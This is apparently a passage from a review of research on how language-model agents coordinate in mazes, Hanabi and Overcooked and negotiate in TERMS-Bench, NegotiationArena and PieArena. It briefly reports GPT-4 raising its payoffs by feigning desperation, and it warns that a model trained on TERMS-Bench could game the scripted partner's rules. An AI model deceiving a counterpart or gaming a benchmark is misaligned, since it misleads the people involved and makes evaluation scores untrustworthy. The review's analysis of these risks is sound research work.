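The solo and paired conditions also differ in ways other than the presence of a partner. A solo agent plans a whole route and then gets a second prompt to review it before submitting. A pair can't take back a step once both agents have agreed to it, and walking into a wall ends the game. The prompts also tell the agents that they are being timed and should hurry. Some of the gap may therefore exist because pairs don't get a final check, and a check of this kind made a large difference to GPT-4-turbo in Hanabi. Long conversations are a less likely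 cause, since most games ended within 20 to 40 short messages.

### Who speaks first

Davidson and colleagues also paired strong models with weak ones and varied who sent the first message. The figures in brackets are each model's success rate when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Solved when the stronger starts | Solved when the weaker starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini (82%) | GPT-4.1-mini (1%) | 63% | 18% |
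| o3 (66%) | GPT-4.1-mini (1%) | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 (97%) | GPT-5-nano (5%) | 65% | 51% |
| Grok-4 (84%) | Grok-3 (13%) | 70% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (74%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (4%) | 34% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini (67%) | GPT-4.1 (23%) | 36% | 54% |

A weaker model does much better with a stronger partner, but the pair still does worse than two copies of the stronger model. This is a little surprising, because the stronger agent can veto any bad step.

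Most pairs do better when the stronger model starts. When o3 opens a game, it defines a coordinate system, asks about the cells it can't see and suggests a first step. When GPT-4.1-mini opens, it explains what the map symbols mean and little else. The agent that speaks second tends to copy the style of the first. After an opening from GPT-4.1-mini, o3 still proposed coordinates but no longer tried to put the whole map together, and the pair worked out its route one cell at a time.

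The rule has exceptions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 did 18 points better when the weaker model started, a difference too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing from going first with Flash-Lite, perhaps because it writes very short messages and explains little to its partner.

To test the effect of the opening directly, the researchers let o3 begin a game and then replaced it with a copy of the weaker model. A single message from o3 substantially improved the results of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given away the solution. The researchers also tried the reverse, in which two weak agents started and o3 replaced one of them after two to eight turns. o3 helped less the later it took over.

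A broader analysis of 53 pairings supports the same conclusion. Pairs that planned more than three steps ahead had an average weighted outcome of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the others. Pairs that did more grounding also scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). However, strong models do more of both, and the researchers could adjust only roughly for strength. The experiment with o3's opening message is therefore better evidence that grounding matters.

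The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite do worse together than with their own copies, and the weighted outcome does fall, from 0.39 and 0.36 to about 0.3. But the two models solved 7% to 10% of the mazes together, compared with 1% and 4% with their own copies.

### Sending probabilities in place of free talk

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same task to find out what agents should tell each other. Their agents exchanged messages for several rounds before each step. In one condition, an agent named only its preferred move, while in another it gave a probability for every move.

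A simplified case from their theory shows why sharing probabilities could help. Alice and Bob must choose between A and B, which start out equally likely to be right. Alice has a clue that raises the probability of A to 70%, and Bob has one that lowers it to 55%. Alice also has a second clue, which she can interpret only if she knows Bob's. If they name only their preferred option, Alice says "A", and Bob also says "A" because 55% is still above half. He would have said the same if his clue had raised the probability to 85%, so Alice learns nothing and sticks with A. If Bob instead says "55%", Alice can work out his clue and use it to interpret her second one. The probability of A then falls to 45%, and she switches to B. In this model, agents that name only their preferred option choose the worse one a quarter of the time.

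This works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that moves rated at 70% are right about 70% of the time, and the LLMs' probabilities were not. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move, and for GPT-4.1-mini it helped only slightly. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct the probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds of messages, the correction at least doubled the success rate of all four models.

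Much of that gain may have little to do with cooperation. The goal is always at the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right. This rule worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano pass on their full answers, and the success rate was close to zero. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map, so the collaboration gap persists in at least some small models from 2026. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Davidson and colleagues, because Shi and colleagues used only mazes with a single solution and limited how long the models could reason.

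### Hanabi with reasoning models

Hanabi scores have risen since GPT-4-turbo, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. They compared three levels of help in the prompt:

- **Minimal help.** The prompt describes the table, the other players' cards and what hints have directly revealed to each player.
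- **Full help.** The prompt also lists what each card could still be, gives general advice on strategy and tells the model to calculate probabilities step by step.
- **Own notes.** The prompt contains neither those lists nor the other players' knowledge. The model has to work these out, write them down and use its notes on the next turn.

Even with minimal help, reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25, while the other models averaged fewer than 10. GPT-4-turbo had needed two extra prompting steps to reach 13.3. The table shows average scores by level of help, where Ramesh and colleagues report them.

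| Model | Reasoning model | From minimal to full help | From full help to own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | +4.4 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | +2.9 | −3.7 |
| o4-mini | yes | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| Grok-3-mini | yes | | −2.1 |
| o3 | yes | | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 family | no | −2.4 | |
| Grok-3 | no | −3.9 | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | no | −4.1 | |

Nearly all the models without extended reasoning played worse with extra help. But Grok-3-mini's average rose from 14.9 points with only its own notes to about 17 with full help, and o4-mini's rose from 11.3 to about 15. Playing with only one's own notes is closest to what human players do, and experienced players score roughly 18 to 23.

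Another benchmark, *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), reports much lower scores for 14 models tested in teams of five. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 on a 100-point scale, or 7.5 points out of 25. GPT-4.1 scored 7.1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9. In two-player Hanabi, R1 scored 14.2 with minimal help in tests by Ramesh and colleagues, but 6 in an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench. Hanabi scores vary so much between setups that it is unsafe to compare them across papers.

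Liang and colleagues also tested theory of mind during play. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it recorded its reason and predicted how the other player would interpret the hint. The recipient recorded its actual interpretation, and another LLM judged how well these statements matched. R1 scored 87 out of 100 for understanding the reason behind a hint and 68 for predicting how its own hints would be interpreted. Across the 14 models, understanding hints correlated more strongly with the game score (0.76) than predicting interpretations did (0.58). The researchers conclude that understanding a partner matters more for teamwork, but with only 14 models the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Each model also played only with copies of itself, which may inflate the scores for understanding hints.

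Ramesh and colleagues tested teams that mixed models. Replacing one o4-mini agent with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised a five-player team's score by about 1.7 points, even though Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns. Unlike many programs trained by self-play, these two models coped with an unfamiliar partner. However, the researchers tested only one pair of models and call the evidence preliminary.

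Training can also improve an LLM's teamwork. After reinforcement learning on ratings of Hanabi moves, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gained 7.5 points with full help and came within about three points of o4-mini. Its success rate also rose from about 61% to 72% in a different team game, in which ten agents each choose a number to try to hit a hidden total and learn only whether their sum was too high or too low.

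### Hanabi with imitations of human players

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human proxies from 147,621 games played on hanab.live. They first trained networks to predict the human player's next move. These networks played badly in unfamiliar positions and scored zero in at least two thirds of the three-player games they played among themselves. So the researchers trained them further using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the human style. After that, the proxies almost never scored zero.

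The finished proxies pick the move the human made 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% of the time in three-player games. They also give hints about as often as people do. But the players they imitate all follow the H-Group conventions, a shared set of rules for reading extra meaning into hints. These players also score well, with an average above 23 in the published sample of two-player games.

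The table shows how other players did with these proxies. Each cell gives the mean score and then the median.

| Player | Two-player game | Three-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies with each other | 22.8, 23 | 20.9, 21 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.0, 22 | |
| Program trained with an imitation of human play | 19.4, 20 | 11.9, 12 |
| Program trained by self-play | 10.2, 14 | 6.3, 0 |
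| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9, 0 | 14.6, 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4, 0 | 14.4, 18 |

R1 was the only LLM tested, and because of the cost it played 100 games while the other entrants played 1,000. Its median score in the two-player game was zero. A team scores zero under the challenge's rules once it makes three mistakes, so at least half of those games probably ended that way. Explaining the H-Group conventions in the prompt nearly doubled R1's mean score, which suggests that misreading hints was part of the problem. Off-Belief Learning did more than twice as well without using any human games, so a partner doesn't have to know the conventions to play well with people who use them.

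In the three-player game, R1 scored higher than every other entrant without access to the full set of human games. However, Off-Belief Learning was not entered, and the next-best program was less than a point behind. A weak player may lower the team's score less when it has two teammates.

Dizdarević and colleagues write that only games with real people can fully validate the proxies. Trained programs had already played Hanabi with live strangers in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). Two programs scored higher with a mixed group of players than human experts did, although each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts did better with other experts. There were few games, but the results suggest that people also depend on shared conventions and can struggle with strangers.

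### Live partners and response delay

To disguise the programs, the researchers in that study made them wait before each move, and wait longer when the choice was less clear. A pause does no harm in Hanabi, where players take turns, but it can in the original Overcooked video game, where both cooks move at once, food burns and orders expire.

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) argues that asking an LLM for every move is too slow for such a game. At GPT-4-turbo's eight seconds per move, a standard Overcooked-AI game would take about 53 minutes. In LLM-Coordination, the game paused until the model chose its move, so the delay didn't hurt its performance. The extended reasoning that raises scores in Hanabi could be a handicap with a live partner.

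*Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compares LLM agents with people, who handle routine decisions quickly and save slow deliberation for harder ones. Most LLM agents reason slowly about everything. The paper proposes splitting the agent into a fast part that keeps it moving and a slow part that plans.

*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) builds on the same theory and includes a study in which 71 people used a keyboard to cook with AI agents in real time. The researchers kept data from 68 of them, aged 18 to 31, with 36 on one kitchen map and 32 on another. They watched recordings of the games and excluded people who made no attempt to cooperate. This removes careless participants, but it could also remove people who gave up because the agent was slow or unhelpful, which would make the agent look better than it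 was.

Live partners also talk, often indirectly. For example, a player who says that the soup order is about to run out of time wants somebody to cook soup. The 2023 study lists such remarks, along with vague references, as a separate difficulty for AI cooks. The standard Overcooked-AI test doesn't cover them. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game with tasks that encourage the agents to talk, and measures how they work together during the task as well as what they deliver.

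### Does good self-play predict good teamwork?

The maze results allow a rough check because Davidson and colleagues tested four widely used models in every combination. The right-hand column shows each model's average success rate with the other three models, across both speaking orders.

| Model | With its own copy | With the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 82% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 63% |
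| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 45% |

Self-play ranks the models roughly correctly but badly underrates Claude Sonnet 4. Two copies of that model sometimes kept exchanging requests to confirm the last step and never proposed the next one. At other times they explored separately, which the checking program couldn't track. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started the game with Claude as its partner, the pair solved 75% of the mazes, more than two copies of Gemini did.

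Self-play scores are a worse guide to how a model does with human-like partners. In two-player Hanabi, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with its own copy but only 5.4 with the human proxies. The true drop is probably smaller, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after a third mistake and Dizdarević and colleagues did not. But R1 did far better with the proxies in three-player games, which its self-play scores would not have predicted. Neither kind of test penalizes delay, because copies and proxies will wait indefinitely for the next move.

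## TERMS-Bench: bargaining with a counterpart whose payoffs are known

When two language models haggle and one gets a bad price, it may have bargained badly or faced a tough partner. The agreement rate doesn't show which, because a buyer who accepts every opening price always gets a deal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the models with a scripted partner. In its test, TERMS-Bench, an agent bargains over a price without knowing the partner's payoffs or rules. The evaluator knows both and can therefore trace roughly where the agent went wrong.

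### When both sides are language models

NegotiationArena, an earlier set of games, shows why blame is hard to assign. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) ran it with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* In the buyer-seller game, an object costs the seller 40 to produce and is worth 60 to the buyer, and neither knows the other's figure. The seller names a price, and the two then take turns for up to ten rounds.

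As the buyer, GPT-4 paid an average of 41, which gave it 19 of the 20 points available. Some of that success probably came from GPT-3.5, the seller, misreading its instructions in 20% of its games and thinking it had to sell for exactly 40.

A model can also play worse when its partner plays badly. In the classic ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Bianchi and colleagues let the players exchange counteroffers over several rounds of a $100 game. In one game, GPT-4 offered a fair split and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice and ended up offering most of its money.

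The researchers also tested GPT-4 with different personalities. When they told it to beg and pretend to be desperate, its payoffs against an ordinary copy of GPT-4 rose by 20%. A version told to be cunning and insult its opponent won 82% of the ultimatum games that had a winner, but its average payoff was no higher than that of an ordinary GPT-4 because some of its talks collapsed. A win rate that excludes failed talks doesn't reflect those lost payoffs, just as an agreement rate doesn't reflect bad prices.

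### The scripted partner

In TERMS-Bench, the agent plays the buyer in half the games and the seller in the other half. The scripted partner's hidden "type" consists of the worst price it will accept, its urgency (from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent sees only prices and messages.

A scripted seller responds to each bid in up to three steps:

1. It may accept, but never at a price below its own limit. Acceptance becomes more likely if the bid is high, the seller is urgent or the deadline is near.
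2. If it doesn't accept, it may walk away. This can happen only from the middle of the game onwards, and only if the bid is below its limit.
3. Otherwise, it makes a counteroffer.

The counteroffer closes part of the distance between the seller's last price and its limit:

new price = last price − *λ* × (last price − limit) + noise

The rate *λ* is 0.12 plus 0.28 times the seller's urgency. A conciliatory stance adds 0.10, and an aggressive stance subtracts 0.10. The rate also falls when the agent has recently made large concessions, so a buyer that concedes quickly gets smaller price cuts.

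Another language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the decision into words. It can make the message friendly or tense, but it can't change the price. Zhang and colleagues can therefore vary the partner's tone separately from its behaviour, and they do so with six families of partner:

| Family | Reaction to the agent's concessions | Tone of its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | weak | reflects its stance |
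| Taciturn | weak | always neutral |
| Expressive | strong | reflects its stance |
| Strategic | strong | always neutral |
| Stochastic | moderate, with noisy prices | reflects its stance only loosely |
| Adversarial | strongest, with 80% of partners aggressive | always tense and pressing |

Each agent plays 1,800 games, and all agents face the same sequence of partners and limits. A deal is possible in 1,200 of the games, half of which have a more urgent partner than usual. In the other 600, the seller's limit is above the buyer's, and the agent should leave without a deal.

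### One negotiation in numbers

Suppose prices can range from 0 to 100, the agent is a buyer who values the object at 60, and the scripted seller's cost is 40. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off. The **surplus** is the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, here 20 points, and the price determines how the two divide it.

The seller is a neutral one from the candid family, with an urgency of 0.5. Its *λ* is then 0.12 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.26. If it opens at 70 and the buyer makes no concessions, its next prices (leaving out the noise) are 62.2, 56.4, 52.2, 49.0 and 46.7. The buyer's choices lead to very different results:

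| Outcome | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts the third price | 56.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 18% |
| They meet in the middle | 50.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Buyer accepts the sixth price | 46.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67% |
| Seller accepts a bid of 42 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Either side walks away | none | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A buyer who takes the third price ends up nearly 10 points worse off than one who waits for the sixth. Raising bids too quickly can also hurt the buyer. An aggressive seller from the adversarial family, with the same urgency, almost stops cutting its price if the buyer raises its bids by 10 points a round.

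A buyer who is too stubborn may instead lose the deal. If the buyer keeps bidding 30, which is below the seller's cost, the seller's chance of walking away rises from 18% in round five to 50% in round ten. By the end of round nine, more than four in five such negotiations would have collapsed, losing the pair all 20 points.

TERMS-Bench scores the agent on its average share of the surplus over the games in which a deal was possible. This equals its agreement rate multiplied by its average share when it agrees. An agent that takes 80% of the surplus when it agrees, but agrees in only half of these games, scores 40%. An agent that always agrees to an even split scores 50%.

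### The reference policy and the optimality gap

Because the partner's rules are fixed, a computer can find a nearly ideal strategy for bargaining with it. Zhang and colleagues call this strategy the **reference policy**. It starts with a probability for each possible type of partner and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after every price and message. It chooses a bid by working backwards from the last round.

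For example, suppose the seller asks for 58 in the last round, so that accepting would earn the buyer 2 points. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 50. Under the published acceptance rule, a bid of 42 succeeds 65% of the time if the cost is 40 and never if it is 50, for an expected gain of about 5.9 points. A bid of 52 succeeds more often but earns less when it does, for an expected gain of 5.7, so the low bid is slightly better. If the chance that the cost is 40 drops to 40%, the expected gains become 4.7 and 5.6, and the buyer should bid 52. The policy computes the value of every situation in the last round, then uses those values to choose the best move in the round before, and so on back to the start.

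The **optimality gap** is the reference policy's average gain minus the agent's. It slightly overstates the agent's shortcomings, because the reference policy receives the tone of each message as a label, while the agent has to infer it from the text. The policy is also ideal only for this script, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and may not be a good way to bargain with a person.

### Results for 13 agents

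The agents are 12 models at or near the frontier in early 2026, plus GPT-4o mini as a weaker comparison. The last row shows a simple program that closes 30% of the distance to its own limit with each new offer.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share of surplus when it agrees | Share of surplus overall | Percentage of reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
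| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 63.3% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 66.7% |
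| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Simple 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 42.7% |

Every model except GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the agreement rate hardly distinguishes them. Their shares of the surplus differ much more. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, had the highest agreement rate but the second-lowest share. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are effectively tied for first place, but most of the larger differences are real. Few other tests of negotiating agents include enough games to support such comparisons.

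GPT-4o mini missed nearly half the possible deals and did worse than the simple rule. Only Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to a deal when none was possible, at a rate of 0.17%, or one game in 600.

The ranking was also similar with more realistic prices. Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial price ranges with price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon and retested 11 of the models. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. In a further version with business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 purchasing scenarios, compared with $48,776 for the best simple rule.

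A higher score does not mean that an agent is more cooperative, because the surplus in each game is fixed and every extra point for the agent is one less for its partner. Doubao secured the joint gain in 99.9% of the games and split it almost evenly, while Claude Opus 4.6 secured it slightly less often and kept more for itself. For an employer who wants the best price, Claude is the better negotiator. The agreement rate is a more relevant measure of whether agents find joint gains, and nearly all current models do very well on it.

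### Why agents fall short

Zhang and colleagues check whether an agent misses a possible deal, agrees when it should leave, breaks the rules (for example by bidding above its own limit) or misjudges its partner. To measure misjudgement, they ask the agent in each round to estimate the partner's limit, urgency and stance.

Accurate estimates didn't lead to good prices. Grok 4.20 had the smallest average error but only a middling share of the surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest error and came fifth. The frontier models' estimates also failed to improve during a negotiation, even though each round gave them more evidence.

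To find out how much better information would help, the researchers reran negotiations under two extra conditions. In one, the agent received the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for each type of partner. In the other, it learned the partner's actual type. They then divided the optimality gap into three parts:

- **Inference** is what the agent gains from having the correct probabilities.
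- **Uncertainty** is what it gains from learning the actual type as well.
- **Control** is the distance that still separates it from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy earns 18 points and an agent earns 12. The agent earns 13 when it has the correct probabilities and 16 when it knows the counterpart's type. Of the 6-point gap, 1 point is due to inference (12 to 13), 3 to uncertainty (13 to 16) and 2 to control (16 to 18). The table gives the split for four of the agents. Each row adds up to 100%, so some entries follow from the others.

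| Agent | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o mini barely improved even when given full information about its partner, so its problem was using that information. The stronger models improved a lot when told the partner's type, but much less when given the correct probabilities.

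The label "uncertainty" wrongly suggests bad luck, because the reference policy doesn't know the partner's type either. It uses the same probabilities as the agent in the first condition and earns more. For Claude Opus 4.7, then, about 99% of the gap comes from failing to turn good probabilities into good offers. The odd figure of 130% probably arises because an agent that knows the seller's exact limit has better information than the reference policy and can beat it. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute such results to the coarse grid of prices and types used to calculate the policy, which may also contribute.

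Candid and taciturn partners follow the same pricing rules and differ only in tone, as do expressive and strategic ones. All 13 models got a share 1 to 6 points smaller when friendly or hostile messages reflected the partner's stance, even though those messages contained useful information. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes them bargain worse. Answering warmth with generosity is a mistake against this scripted partner, but it could be sensible with a person whose goodwill matters later.

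### A negotiation that can create value

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a supply-chain contract in which the agents' choices affect both the size of the surplus and how it is divided. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), and the seller considers the two equally likely.

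With these prices, the best order is the average demand. If demand is high, an order of 80 units gives the pair an expected joint profit of about $2,160, while 60 units give $1,795. If demand is low, 40 units give $960 and 60 units only $595. The payment divides the profit between them. An agent that helps find the right quantity increases the joint profit, so this test measures cooperation better than haggling over a single price does.

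In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves rather than a scripted partner, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and the other's strategy, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| | LLM agents | Equilibrium |
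|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98.9% | 100% |
| Share of best joint profit | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of best joint profit after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Under discounting, each side's profit is multiplied by its discount factor for every round after the first. A $100 profit agreed in round three is worth $81 (0.9² × $100) with a factor of 0.9, but only $16 with a factor of 0.4. Both agents know both factors. Liang and Xu used four combinations of factors, two of which gave one side a factor of 0.4. Delay alone lowered the agents' results by between 21 and 34 percentage points, depending on the combination.

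One reason for the delay is that sellers who spoke first proposed about 60 units on average, a compromise that suits neither high nor low demand. In the equilibrium, a seller makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer counters, which reveals the demand within two rounds.

The fall from 95.4% to 66.2% depends heavily on the chosen discount factors. If both sides had a factor of 0.99, the same deals would keep roughly 94% of the best joint profit. A round between LLM agents takes seconds, so few firms would lose much by waiting for a third one. Liang and Xu accordingly call discounting a stress test and don't treat it as an estimate of real costs. Even so, agents that knew delay was expensive responded to it only weakly. They took 3.39 rounds when both factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4.

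Some of the contracts behind the high agreement rate were also very bad. When GPT-4o mini negotiated with a copy of itself, 36.2% of the negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side, although the prompt told both to refuse such deals. The three strongest models never signed one. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o mini never broke its own limit, but it turned down far too many good deals. Comparing a price with a limit is simpler than calculating an expected profit from uncertain demand, as a buyer in the supply chain has to do.

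When a model negotiates with itself, a lopsided split of the profit could come from a strong buyer or a weak seller. In self-play, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91% of the profit as the buyer. Liang and Xu then paired it with other companies' models. As a buyer, Qwen got 61% against Google's Gemini-3-Pro, a good but unremarkable result. As a seller, it kept only 21% against Gemini and 34% against GPT-5.2. Most of its success as a buyer in self-play therefore came from its copy's weakness as a seller.

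The equilibrium does not solve this attribution problem, because it is the best play only when both sides follow it. An agent with a slow or confused partner may have to depart from it to get a good result. The reference policy in TERMS-Bench is a fairer standard for an individual agent because it is calculated for the agent's actual partner.

### What a scripted partner leaves out

The script makes attribution possible partly because it leaves out much of what happens in a negotiation. None of the published formulas for the partner's prices or decisions includes the agent's words. The partner responds to bids, timing and concessions, but an agent can't persuade it, make it angry or gain its trust. Tricks such as the feigned desperation that raised GPT-4's payoffs in NegotiationArena would therefore fail here, but the test also can't measure honest persuasion.

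The script also tolerates low bids more than many people would. It never walks away from a bid above its limit, no matter how low, and in the main test delay doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. In the example above, a buyer who simply repeats a bid of 42 has about a 94% chance that the neutral seller accepts within five rounds. A person might well refuse out of annoyance, or wait for a better offer after noticing that the buyer never raises the bid.

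This creates a risk if developers train models on the test. A model could raise its score by learning to estimate the partner's limit, bid just above it and wait, without necessarily getting better at bargaining with anyone else. The six families and hidden types make this harder, because the model still has to guess the limit and aggressive partners penalise a buyer who never moves. But all six families use the same equations with different settings, so a fairer test of a trained model would include partners that follow rules it has never encountered.

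Zhang and colleagues based the counterpart's components on research into opening offers, concessions and deadlines, but did not fit it to records of people bargaining. They don't claim that it is realistic, and they name studies with people as an important next step. In PieArena, GPT-5 bargains with business-school students, but their payoffs and strategies are not known exactly, unlike those of the counterpart in TERMS-Bench. Neither TERMS-Bench nor LLM-Deliberation tests commitment, whereas CoopEval examines whether binding contracts help agents cooperate when they could otherwise defect.

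## PieArena: GPT-5 negotiates against business-school students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 bargain with students who had just finished a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Other students bargained with each other. The researchers also had 13 models negotiate with copies of themselves and with one another, which produced more than 25,000 transcripts.

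### A larger share or a larger pie

In PieArena, a party's gain from a deal is its payoff minus its BATNA. The "pie" is what TERMS-Bench calls the surplus, the sum of the two parties' gains, and a party's share is its own gain divided by the pie:

*s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ

*P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂

*p*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / *P*

Here *u*ᵢ is the payoff and *b*ᵢ is the BATNA. The researchers divide *P* by the largest pie available in the scenario to measure how much of the possible joint gain a pair achieved.

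Take the developer and the neighbourhood association with their block of flats, whose BATNAs were 55 and 35. Two deals beat both BATNAs:

| Deal | Developer's gain | Association's gain | Pie | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, 25% affordable | 30 | 45 | 75 | 40% |
| Low, 10% affordable | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |

The low building gives the developer a larger share but only a sixth of the gain. Negotiation teachers call raising one's own share "claiming value" and enlarging the pie "creating value". Only creating value produces a joint gain, because whatever one party claims, the other loses.

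### The scenarios

Zhu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from MBA negotiation courses. These are the main ones:

| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Issues | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street | sale of a small multi-unit property | 1 | students against GPT-5 |
| Hire Talent | senior marketing job | 7 | students against GPT-5, models against each other |
| SnyderMed | short-term consulting job | 6 | pairs of students, pairs of copies |
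| Service Quote | removal of storm debris | 1 | models against each other |
| IP License | licence for a health-related compound | 2 | models against each other |

The parties exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs.

When price is the only issue, the pie is fixed, as in TERMS-Bench. In the job scenarios, the two sides can create value because they value the issues differently. In SnyderMed, the candidate values a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary, up to a limit, while the bonus costs the firm only slightly more than the salary would. Suppose, for illustration, that a $10,000 bonus costs the firm $10,500 and is worth $13,000 to the candidate. If the candidate gives up $12,000 of salary to get it, the firm is $1,500 better off and the candidate $1,000.

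The joint gain in IP License is odder. The inventor is more optimistic than the firm that regulators will approve the compound, so a bonus payable on approval looks valuable to the inventor and cheap to the firm. Both sides expect to gain from it, but their estimates can't both be right, so some of the joint gain they expect isn't real.

### The students and their incentives

The data cover 167 negotiations involving students: 23 between pairs of students in SnyderMed, 89 against GPT-5 in Main Street and 55 against GPT-5 in Hire Talent. Fewer than half of the participants in the GPT-5 negotiations were recorded as MBA students, and most of the rest were on other business programmes.

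Students played the Main Street scenario in class during the final lecture, always as the seller, with GPT-5 as the buyer. The researchers randomly assigned who spoke first and whether GPT-5 played alone or with a scaffold ("pro" mode). Students played Hire Talent as a take-home assignment, after extra teaching on how to trade concessions across several issues. GPT-5 always had the scaffold in this scenario, and the researchers randomly assigned both the roles and who spoke first.

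Students received course credit and individual feedback, and they wrote an analysis of their own performance in place of a final paper. Each could make only one deal, and those who completed one entered a lottery for $200. Even a bad deal qualified, so students had a small reason to accept a poor offer. In response, Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments that found little effect of financial incentives on average behaviour in bargaining. They also think that having to write about the negotiation encouraged students to take it seriously.

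### How GPT-5 did against the students

The analysis uses samples in which each side spoke first equally often. The effect size in the table is a rank-biserial correlation, which would be −1 if GPT-5 gained more than the student in every negotiation and 1 if the student always gained more.

| | Main Street, GPT-5 alone | Main Street, with scaffold | Hire Talent, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 34 | 34 | 40 |
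| Students' average gain | $83,721 | $75,176 | 28,388 points |
| GPT-5's average gain | $116,279 | $124,824 | 22,682 points |
| Students' share | 42% | 38% | 54% |
| Effect size | −0.484 | −0.825 | 0.201 |
| *p*-value | 0.019 | below 0.0001 | 0.27 |

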